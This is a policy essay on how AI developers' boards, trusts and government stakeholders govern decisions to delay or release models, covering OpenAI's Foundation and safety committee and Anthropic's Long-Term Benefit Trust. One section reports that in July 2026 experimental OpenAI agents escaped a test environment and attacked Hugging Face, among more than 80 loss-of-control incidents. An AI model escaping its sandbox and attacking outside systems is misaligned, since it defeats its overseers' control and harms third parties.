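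Yet the same administration restricted powerful models in the summer of 2026. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic withdrew the models worldwide. The department lifted the order on June 30, and the company restored Fable 5 with extra cybersecurity safeguards after talks with the government, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

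In late June, at the government's request rather than under an order, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to users the government had approved. Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The limits ended about two weeks later. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the discussions but did not say what they were, so it is impossible to tell how much safer they made the model. A White House official denied that OpenAI had needed permission to release the model, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

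These are real release decisions in which the state favoured waiting, and it got what it wanted at both companies without owning shares or choosing directors. Anthropic's directors had to obey the order whatever it cost shareholders. But the administration was mainly worried about foreign access and threats to national security. It might have been less interested in a model that endangered its American users in other ways, such as by harming their mental health.

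### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In another dispute with Anthropic, the government wanted fewer restrictions on its use of AI. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 and later sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. When the talks failed, it designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that restricts military use of a supplier's products.

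Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers. In August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, found one designation "illegal and baseless" (NPR, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). She held that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026).

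The restrictions continued after the ruling. A week later a Pentagon official said the company was still designated a risk, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider it a security risk to keep building Claude into its systems. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

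The two assurances Anthropic wanted were safeguards, and the state tried to make the company give them up. The Pentagon does have a serious argument. An elected government answers for how it fights wars, and it may reasonably object to a supplier setting limits that Congress has not. The department's lawyers also told Judge Lin that AI models are too large and opaque for it to inspect as it would hardware, which is a kind of safety concern.

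If the government had held half of Anthropic under S. 4825 at the time, its representatives could have argued that unrestricted military use served "public safety". One of the seven commissioners would have represented public safety or national security interests. If the representatives had won a majority on the board, the company would have dropped its conditions without any designation or lawsuit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors would ordinarily have had to weigh the interests of people under surveillance, but the proper-purpose clause would have let the representatives override that duty.

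### Holding the clause to its purpose

Whether such a clause helps depends on what an ordinary board would have done. If a company whose board the fund controls had ten doubtful releases, an ordinary board might have delayed four for business reasons and launched the other six. A cautious commission could have its directors delay those six too, while a commission that wanted speed could have them launch the four that would have been delayed. Assuming every delay is worth the same to society, the clause does more good than harm only if the commission is cautious more than 40% of the time.

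Fixed goals would improve those odds if Congress defined them more precisely. "Public safety" is broad enough to justify either withholding a weapon or supplying one. A statute could define it as reducing the risk that the company's models cause serious harm, and rank it above the other four goals.

Congress could also make the immunity one-sided, protecting directors who vote for a precaution that an independent evaluator has recommended, but not directors who vote to remove a safeguard. A director who wanted to launch would then need an honest business reason, as at any other company. The rule might protect some needless delays, though a time limit on each precaution would help contain them. It also wouldn't stop a board from dropping a safeguard when that was profitable.

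Protection from dismissal has become much less dependable since Sanders introduced the bill. The bill would let the president dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a formula that many older statutes use. Eleven days after he introduced it, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal in this way. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that similar protections at dozens of agencies are now on "precarious legal footing". The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history, which a new AI commission could not claim. The commission's defenders could argue that it would be acting as an investor when it voted its shares, not exercising executive power.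 But it would be carrying out a statute inside private companies, and judges may well treat that as executive power.

The Congressional Research Service suggests voting rules as another check. Congress could require five of the seven commissioners to approve each representative. Since no party could hold more than four seats on the commission, the president's party would need at least one vote from outside it. But a divided commission might choose nobody, leaving its board seats empty or its existing directors in place.

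Published votes would help the public see whether the representatives were doing their job, but the bill's disclosure rules contain a mistake. The commission would have to report each year on the positions taken by "each commissioner serving on the board of directors" of an AI company. Another clause bars anyone on such a board from being a commissioner, so under the literal wording the report would cover no one. The drafters presumably meant "representative".

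Correcting that word would not be enough, because the report must also leave out important information that the company has not made public. That would usually include the results of a failed test on an unreleased model. Every quarter, the commission would publish how it voted at shareholder meetings, but shareholders rarely vote on whether to release a product. Congress could instead require the commission to publish each representative's vote on a release, with reasons, as soon as the model is on sale. That would be too late to stop the launch, but senators could question the commissioners about it before the next one.

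## OpenAI: a nonprofit that appoints the board and a charter clause on safety

OpenAI's directors already work under a rule like the proper-purpose clause in Sanders's bill, but theirs is in the company's charter and covers only safety and security. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints them. The foundation had wider powers over the business in 2023, when its board tried to replace the chief executive and failed.

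### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. Investors could not elect or remove board members.

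On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nobody seriously disputed their legal power to do so. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. The dismissal also put at risk a planned share sale that valued the company at $86 billion, in which many employees had been about to sell. Within five days the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

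*Artificial Intelligence*, part of a Harvard Law Review survey, uses the word "superstakeholders" for staff and investors with this much influence. AI start-ups are especially exposed to them because these companies rely on scarce talent and on the resources of big technology companies. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not worries about product safety, so the episode doesn't show how staff would treat a board that held back a model. A government that had just rescued a developer would have one advantage over the 2023 board, because the company would need the government's money, but the government's appointees would still need the staff to stay.

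### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would not control. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, supervise charities in their states, and both pressed for a different plan. In October 2025 they agreed not to object to a restructuring that left the nonprofit in control. In return, OpenAI made the commitments set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

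The business is now called OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of it when the restructuring closed, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, rather than from its 26% stake. Class N shares give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove any of them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or, with an exception for some acquisitions, issue new shares that can vote for directors.

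Shareholders other than the Foundation have limited power to dismiss directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition of legal and AI safety campaigners, explains that a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove a director, but that these shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it, so the removal would need Microsoft's support. The Foundation would also choose the replacement, so investors could use this power to harass a cautious board but would struggle to install reckless directors.

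The Foundation's board also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can require precautions, including halting a release, even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. A contract between the Foundation and the company is supposed to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's decisions on safety and security. The committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not a director of the company but can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as the directors. Unlike a lone government-appointed director, the committee can stop a launch without winning a vote of the company's board.

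### A duty to the mission alone

Section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets a company's charter change how the board exercises its powers. OpenAI Group's charter relies on this provision to require directors to consider only the mission when they deal with safety and security, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".

This rule removes the doubt that ordinary company law creates about the release decision. The directors can accept that waiting costs shareholders a net $0.7 billion, record that figure in the minutes and still vote to wait, because waiting spares outsiders $7.5 billion. A director of any public benefit corporation could probably justify the same vote as a reasonable balance between shareholders and outsiders, but could also decide that the shareholders' loss mattered more. Not For Private Gain warned before the restructuring that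 directors of a public benefit corporation would not have to put the mission first unless its charter said so. At OpenAI, a director who votes to launch because waiting would cost shareholders money breaks the rule.

OpenAI's mission refers to all of humanity, so its directors should count the full $7.5 billion, including harm abroad that a government might ignore.

A financially healthy OpenAI might not need the clause for a decision like this one. If an accident would wipe out its $852 billion valuation, the 1.5-percentage-point cut in risk would save shareholders an expected $12.8 billion, far more than the $1 billion cost of waiting. The clause matters more if the accident would hurt outsiders badly without ruining the company, or if the company has already lost most of its value and needs a rescue.

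A director might still argue that launching serves the mission, because $1 billion in sales would pay for safety research or because launching first keeps OpenAI ahead of less careful rivals. The Foundation would also bear about $0.18 billion of the net loss through its shares, money it could have spent on medical research. The clause allows these arguments because they concern what the money would do for humanity. But on the example's figures, the money from the lost sales would have to do more than $7.5 billion of good to justify the launch.

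The wording of the mission affects how easily a director can make such arguments. Fortune (2026) reported that the nonprofit had removed all references to safety from the mission statement in its 2025 tax form. The removal does not change the directors' duty, which depends on the mission in the charter. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) described that mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI. Still, a director in a hurry could more easily defend a launch under a mission that mentioned only benefits.

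No court has yet ruled on the clause. An investor could argue that it conflicts with the balancing duty in Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations, because it forbids directors to consider shareholders' interests on some subjects. OpenAI could reply that section 141(a) expressly allows a charter to depart from the usual rules. If the investor won, the directors could still delay the model's release under the balancing rule, which protects an informed and disinterested decision unless no sensible person would have approved it. But the clause would no longer forbid them to release the model for financial reasons.

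### The Safety and Security Committee's record

In May 2026, Kolter testified about the committee's work in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had brought against the company. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that in many other cases its requests for information before a final review had also held up a model. He said nobody had pushed back.

This is good evidence that the committee functions in practice. However, Not For Private Gain (2026) noted in a review of the agreements' first year that OpenAI had not explained when or why the committee used its powers. The committee is older than the restructuring, so some of the delays may predate the charter clause. The lack of resistance is also hard to interpret. Managers may have accepted the committee's authority, or they may have considered the delays too minor to oppose.

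The committee's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation also had no chief executive as of September 2026. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The Foundation can afford staff. It has $167 billion in assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The company must also lend it people and technology for free, and if the two disagree about how much is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

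That board is unlikely to seriously disagree with the company, because nine of its 11 members are also directors of the company. Removing a company director would take six votes on the Foundation's board if all members voted, so the two who serve only the Foundation would need four of the nine who serve on both to join them. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* claimed that the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman, who is one of them.

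The overlap does not create conflicting legal duties on safety, because the clause gives the directors the same duty to the mission in both roles. But it makes it harder for the Foundation's members to take a fresh view of decisions they have already discussed as company directors. Some directors also have outside business interests. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review by campaigners, reports that Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, owned shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract. The company's board decides which of its directors count as independent.

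OpenAI has not published a definition of "safety and security". Under the California agreement, the term includes everything the committee's members do in that capacity, so the committee may be able to bring a subject under the clause by taking up that subject. The clause plainly covers the release decision. Cutting the testing budget looks like ordinary management, but it could determine whether the company discovers the danger at all. The document that sets out the committee's powers and the contract that gives it an approval right are also unpublished.

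### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation, but has not disclosed whether the committee knew about earlier failures in the same testing programme or had any part in the decision to continue.

OpenAI had not released the models involved, so a committee that mainly reviewed releases would have acted too late. The charter clause also applies to safety decisions during testing, but directors can only apply it to decisions they know about. OpenAI's committee may have known as little about the attack as GM's board knew about the ignition switch, since the company says it learned of the attack only after Hugging Face found it.

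In September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and then delayed a new one, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised security concerns, according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont does not mention the committee, and an ordinary board might have made the same choice, because by then OpenAI had strong business reasons to be careful. California was investigating it, and AI executives were about to meet the president.

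### A second independent member and a missing report

Both attorneys general had given the Foundation until late October 2026 to have a second director who did not sit on the company's board. On September 9 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on making AI systems behave as people intend and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He also joined the safety committee and can observe the company's board without voting.

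Christiano's appointment clearly satisfied Delaware, which had asked for at least two Foundation directors outside the company's board. California's agreement is less clear, because it refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", which could mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025. But even the *OpenAI Report Card*, which is critical of the company, accepts that his appointment met the requirement. He brings technical knowledge the committee needed, but adding another part-time member does not replace having a staff.

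Christiano also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main body for testing AI models. The OpenAI Foundation says that in that job he will withdraw from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. The Foundation chose him, so he is not a government-appointed director. He also has no vote on the company's board.

The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. It appears not to have done so by early December 2026, more than a month after the first anniversary of the restructuring. The agreement gives no calendar date, so OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of the year. The campaigners had asked it to explain in the report what the committee did before the July incident, which would help the public judge whether the clause is working.

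### Who can enforce the clause

The people an unsafe model might harm still cannot sue the directors. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf, but those who lose money from caution have little reason to demand more. The Foundation can remove directors or take the company to court, but nine of its own members might be the people at fault.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California are the remaining check. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. Not For Private Gain argues that either attorney general could intervene if the committee failed to stop a dangerous release for commercial reasons, or if the Foundation kept company directors who undermined the mission. California can go to court in San Francisco over a breach of its agreement. Its officials are entitled to regular meetings with both organisations,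 and to 21 days' notice before the Foundation approves a change of control, a new mission or a reduction in its own special rights. The 21-day requirement does not mention the safety clause, although the Foundation must give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

An attorney general who accused the directors of releasing a product to make money would have to prove what they were thinking. A director at OpenAI who favours revenue can usually find a reason connected with the mission, just as a cautious director at another company can usually find a business reason to wait. Requiring directors to record their reasons for each release and show them to the attorneys general would make it riskier to give a false reason.

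California chose a simpler route after the July incident. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the Foundation and the company under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to other businesses too. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and put growth ahead of safety. He also says the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information. If that is true, the meetings promised in the agreement did not give him the information he needed.

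Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices. He is also seeking penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing. If the court treated 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court could reach a much larger sum by counting misled customers instead. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than either penalty.

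*OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that a judge dismissed Musk's case after the jury found that he had sued too late. The case therefore did not settle whether the restructuring was lawful.

State enforcement has one advantage over government-appointed directors. Voters in California and Delaware elect their attorneys general, and the president cannot dismiss them. If the federal government owned part of OpenAI and wanted a quick launch, a state attorney general could still sue to defend the mission. But the attorney general would have to act within the three months at stake in the release decision, and might not learn of the danger until the model was on sale.

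### What a share offering might change

OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a share offering in June 2026 but said it had not decided on the timing. Selling shares to the public would not by itself remove the safety clause or the Foundation's power to appoint directors. OpenAI would generally need the Foundation's approval to issue new shares that carry votes for directors. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contract would also survive an offering.

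The offering would reduce the Foundation's percentage of the ordinary shares, making it easier for other investors to remove directors. If the Foundation's stake fell to 15%, they would need about 78% of the remaining votes instead of 90%. The share price would also react publicly to every delay, and employees could sell their shares more easily. That might strengthen the kind of pressure that brought Altman back in 2023. But investors who bought after reading about the clause would have little reason to complain that the directors had followed it.

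The coalition Not For Private Gain also worries that a warrant held by the Foundation will make the committee favour speed. The warrant will give the Foundation more shares if the share price is over ten times higher after 15 years. The effect on a single launch is probably small, because a three-month delay matters little over 15 years and a serious accident could make the warrant worthless.

### What a rescuer would inherit

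If the government rescued OpenAI, the fate of the clause would depend on the form of the rescue.

| Form of rescue | The safety clause | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|---|
| A loan, or shares that cannot vote for directors | Stays in the charter | The Foundation |
| Shares that can vote for directors | Stays unless the parties amend the charter | The Foundation and the government, if the Foundation approves the new votes |
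| Reorganisation in bankruptcy | The plan can keep it or drop it | Whoever the plan names |
| Sale of the business to a new company, as at GM | Applies only if the buyer writes it into the new charter | The buyer |

A government-appointed director who joined the existing company would be free to vote for the delay, and could not lawfully vote against it to protect the Treasury's investment. Because the clause includes the words "or any other interest", the director also could not put the government's diplomatic or military aims ahead of the mission. A government that wanted those aims to count might therefore ask for the clause to be removed. It would have the most leverage when the company was close to collapse, which is also when the Foundation's shares, the source of most of the money it could spend on oversight, would be worth the least.

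A rescuer that wanted caution could demand a similar clause at another developer before paying any money. The board and shareholders would have to approve the change to the charter, and the company would face less legal risk if it also became a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic already is. The rescuer could improve on OpenAI's clause by listing the decisions the new one covers, including training, testing, internal use, releases and the safety budget.

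The government would also have to find someone to enforce the clause. Most companies are not controlled by a charity, so no attorney general could step in on behalf of a charity's beneficiaries. The government could keep a single special share with the right to sue after selling the rest, but a later administration might not want to use that right. A contract could give a state attorney general the same right, so that someone outside the federal government could also act.

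## Anthropic: a trust with votes but no financial stake

A trust chooses most of the directors of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which has no parent charity. The trust's five trustees own no shares in the company. This arrangement resembles the AIG Credit Facility Trust in form, but Anthropic's trustees act for a purpose rather than for the Treasury. The directors they choose may treat harm to outsiders as a reason to wait.

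### How the trustees got their votes

Anthropic and its investors agreed on an early version of the trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, in 2021. Before the committee had elected anyone, the company redesigned it as the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and in 2023 it created a class of shares, Class T, for the Trust alone. Anthropic explained that the general public, unlike customers and suppliers, cannot bargain with a company over the harm it causes them. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so the company had in effect created "a different kind of stockholder".

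The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust", a form that Delaware allows. It has an aim instead of the beneficiaries for whom most trusts hold property. Morley, Berger and Simmerman describe the legal design, which they drafted as Anthropic's outside lawyers, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees must use their powers to make sure the company combines profit with its mission, "the long-term benefit of humanity", and with the interests of people its conduct affects. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Trustees now serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive.

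The Trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and was due to gain a second seat in July 2024 and a third that November, according to a press report quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical essay. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the Trust can fill four of them.

### Trustees and directors in late 2026

Four trustees were in office in late October 2026. Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the Trust and is the only founding trustee left. Another founding trustee, Paul Christiano, has left and is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, who joined in July, led the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 (Anthropic, 2026), so he chaired the Board of Governors when it approved the AIG loan.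 The Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the Trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Trustees hold no shares in Anthropic, but they may still hope for a well-paid job there, which would give them a reason to please the company. Requiring trustees to wait a year or two before joining the company would reduce this problem.

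The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked out who had elected each director before the company sold shares to the public.

| Elected by | Directors on October 7, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Common shareholders | Dario Amodei (chief executive), Daniela Amodei (president) |
| Investors with preferred shares | Yasmin Razavi |
| The Trust | Reed Hastings, Vas Narasimhan, Chris Liddell, and one empty seat |

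Hastings co-founded Netflix, Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell was General Motors' finance chief when it returned to the stock market in 2010. Anthropic did not say who had chosen Liddell, but loops inferred that the Trust had, because the other seats were accounted for.

Jay Kreps, whom the Trust had elected, resigned in May, and five months later the trustees had not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by others. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided if the board had split evenly over a launch. The Trust's directors seem to have outnumbered the others for only a few weeks, between Narasimhan's appointment in April and Kreps's departure.

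### The founders' share

Anthropic (2026) filed publicly for a share offering on October 26. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that trading began on November 19 at $111.50 a share, 34% above the offer price, and briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

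The offering kept the Trust and added a second controlling body. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the last version of the prospectus before the sale, describes a single Class F share held by a company that the seven co-founders own. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors the Trust does not choose. The founders and the trustees therefore choose the whole board between them.

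Members of the public could buy only Class A shares, which together never carry more than 49.9% of the vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes two exceptions to the founders' control. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the votes of their Class F share are split in the same proportions as the public's. If the number of founders at the company stays below three for 90 days, the share disappears. The Trust's Class T share has no expiry date.

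This gives a cautious board more protection from investors than OpenAI's board has. Anthropic's public shareholders cannot remove a director over a delayed model, however many object. They can still sell their shares, and a falling price would hurt the employees, whose support the board also needs.

### What the balancing duty permits

The directors whom the Trust elects have the same balancing duty as the rest of the board and do not owe the trustees their loyalty. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, section 365 of the Delaware Code requires them to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of others affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public benefit. The section does not specify how much weight to give each.

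The release decision shows how much discretion that leaves. Waiting costs shareholders a net $0.7 billion and spares outsiders an expected $7.5 billion in harm. Let *w* be the value a director puts on a dollar of harm to outsiders, relative to a dollar lost by shareholders. The director prefers to wait if 7.5*w* is greater than 0.7, or when *w* is above about 0.09. An ordinary Delaware director must set *w* at zero. An Anthropic director who counts a dollar of harm to outsiders as ten cents would vote to wait, but would vote to launch if they counted it as five.

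A court would probably accept either vote. Section 365 protects a director whose decision is informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. A critic of the launch could argue that no sensible person would accept $7.5 billion of harm for $0.7 billion of profit. The directors could answer that nobody can measure the risk so precisely, or that the revenue would pay for safety research. Delay is therefore easy to defend, but the law does not require it. OpenAI's safety clause, by contrast, forbids its directors to launch for the shareholders' sake.

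ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) included an example from Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley. Even if Twitter's directors had distrusted Elon Musk as an owner, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. A public benefit corporation's board could have weighed that distrust against the price. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the same reporter that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. Existing listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker, are much smaller than Anthropic and offer little guidance.

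Directors also face little risk of paying damages. Under section 365, failing to balance the required interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty if the director had no conflict of interest, unless the charter provides otherwise. The protection is the same whether a director delays a launch or goes ahead with it.

Section 367 limits who can sue over the balance. Plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. Before the offering, 2% of Anthropic would have cost about $19 billion at its May valuation of $965 billion. Now about 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83 would be enough. A foundation that thought the board was neglecting safety could buy enough shares to sue, but it would face the same deferential test and would be unlikely to get a ruling within three months.

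The Trust itself probably could not bring such a case. It owns one share, which has no economic rights, so it falls far short of both thresholds. Its remedy against a reckless director is to remove them.

### What the trustees can do about a launch

The Trust has no power to order a delay, and in this respect it is weaker than OpenAI's safety committee. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), under the prospectus the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Its trustees can advise the company's leaders and replace four directors.

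To use that power in time, the trustees would first have to learn about the danger. The charter entitles the Trust to advance notice of certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, as loops found, but releasing a model to customers may not require notice. The trustees can also ask for any information reasonably suited to their purpose, though the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' secrets or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. Before the launch, they would then have to find four people willing to take over the seats and vote to delay it. The power is therefore more likely to work as a threat, as the possibility of Treasury-appointed directors did at the banks.

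The trustees must also weigh safety against investors' returns, which are part of the Trust's purpose. They have no financial reason to favour a launch, but a trustee could still support one in good faith. Morley and colleagues say that the company can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Either could object if the trustees neglected profit, but the people an accident might hurt could not do the same over safety. No attorney general oversees the Trust as California's and Delaware's oversee the OpenAI Foundation, because the Trust is not the company's charitable parent.

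### The Trust's record and its critics

The public can see whom the Trust has appointed but very little of what it has advised. Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. It expected them to focus on extreme risks, for instance by giving the company's leaders reason to test future models for catastrophic dangers before rushing to be first. Anthropic (2026) published a report on progress towards its mission, which ends with two pages of commentary from the Trust. The company plans to do this every year, although Delaware requires such a report to stockholders only every two years. Regular commentary would let the trustees disagree with the company in public.

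Critics most often object to the Trust's secrecy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a *Wall Street Journal* article, called the Trust opaque and criticized the lack of disclosure of its terms while the company was seeking investors. In early October, loops urged Anthropic to publish both the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which might bind the Trust to choose particular directors. The prospectus later described the Trust's powers over the board, but that summary is no substitute for the agreement itself in working out what happens when the trustees and the company disagree.

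The most serious criticism is that stockholders may be able to overrule the trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The lawyers' own account lends this some support, since it describes a process by which a large enough majority of stockholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority grows over time. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026), an automatically compiled reference page, lists a 75% vote as one of two routes to such a change before November 2025. If the threshold then rose to 85%, holders of just over 15% of the votes could have blocked it.

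Anthropic and its lawyers defend this "failsafe" as a precaution that gives investors a way out if the trustees behave badly. Nobody had tried such a trust before, and Anthropic wrote that it is rare to get something like this right at the first attempt. Morley and colleagues call the Trust "a kind of modest experiment", and Anthropic said it was not ready to recommend it to others. The Trust's novelty was a fair reason for a failsafe in 2023, but it is a less persuasive one for a company worth $2 trillion. Anthropic itself argued that the arrangement should become harder to undo as the stakes rose.

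Since the offering, the company's insiders seem to be the ones who can override the trustees. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees agree. Employees other than the founders hold Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters. Outside investors therefore look like less of a threat to the Trust than the 2024 critics feared, but the staff may be a greater one. OpenAI's staff helped reverse Sam Altman's dismissal by threatening to leave. If Anthropic's trustees chose directors who then dismissed Dario Amodei over safety, he and the other founders could use their votes as well as walk out.

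Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds support his view. The prospectus lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the Trust is intended to have, but the four trustees in office in October came from global health, national security, economics and physics. Stubbs has written about whether scientists can reproduce research done with AI, and he advises the US government on defence and technology, which should help him question test results. The vacant seat would suit someone with professional experience testing dangerous models.

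The slow appointments are harder to excuse, because the Trust's influence depends almost entirely on filling seats. A careful search takes time, and few qualified people have no ties to AI companies. But the prospectus promises the Trust a majority of the board's authorised seats, and each one left empty means one fewer director who could vote to wait.

### Anthropic's Trust and the AIG trust compared

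Both trusts separated the power to choose directors from the financial benefit of owning shares, and in both the trustees stayed out of management, but the trustees had different purposes.

| | AIG Credit Facility Trust | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary | The Treasury, meaning the public purse | None; it serves a purpose |
| Mandate | Serve the Treasury's interests and maximise the stock's value | Balance investors' returns, the people affected and the mission |
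| Votes | Nearly 78% on all matters | Four of seven directors, and no general vote |
| Who picks trustees | The New York Fed, after consulting the Treasury | At first Anthropic's board, now the trustees |
| Lifespan | Two years, until the rescue was unwound | No expiry date |
| Power to sell | Only with the New York Fed's approval | Nothing of financial value to sell |

Anthropic's trustees can count harm to outsiders in the release decision, which AIG's trustees would have had to leave out. Anthropic's trustees also have no sale to prepare for, so a lower share price next quarter matters less to them.

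AIG's trustees had clearer instructions, though. Anyone could check whether the government got its money back, and a congressional committee asked them to account for it. It is harder to check whether Anthropic has served humanity in the long term, and no outside body chooses its trustees or reviews their work. An Anthropic trustee who disagrees with the other four also depends on them for another one-year term, and so is less secure than an AIG trustee was.

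AIG's trustees got much of their information from the New York Fed, and Anthropic's trustees got much of theirs from Anthropic itself. This is a weakness in both trusts, because the trustees might need to question the judgment of the organisation informing them.

### Whether the Trust would survive a rescue

Anthropic was not close to needing a rescue in late 2026. By Mowshowitz's account of the prospectus, it was profitable and had $131 billion on hand before the offering. But it had committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, so a lasting collapse in sales could exhaust that money.

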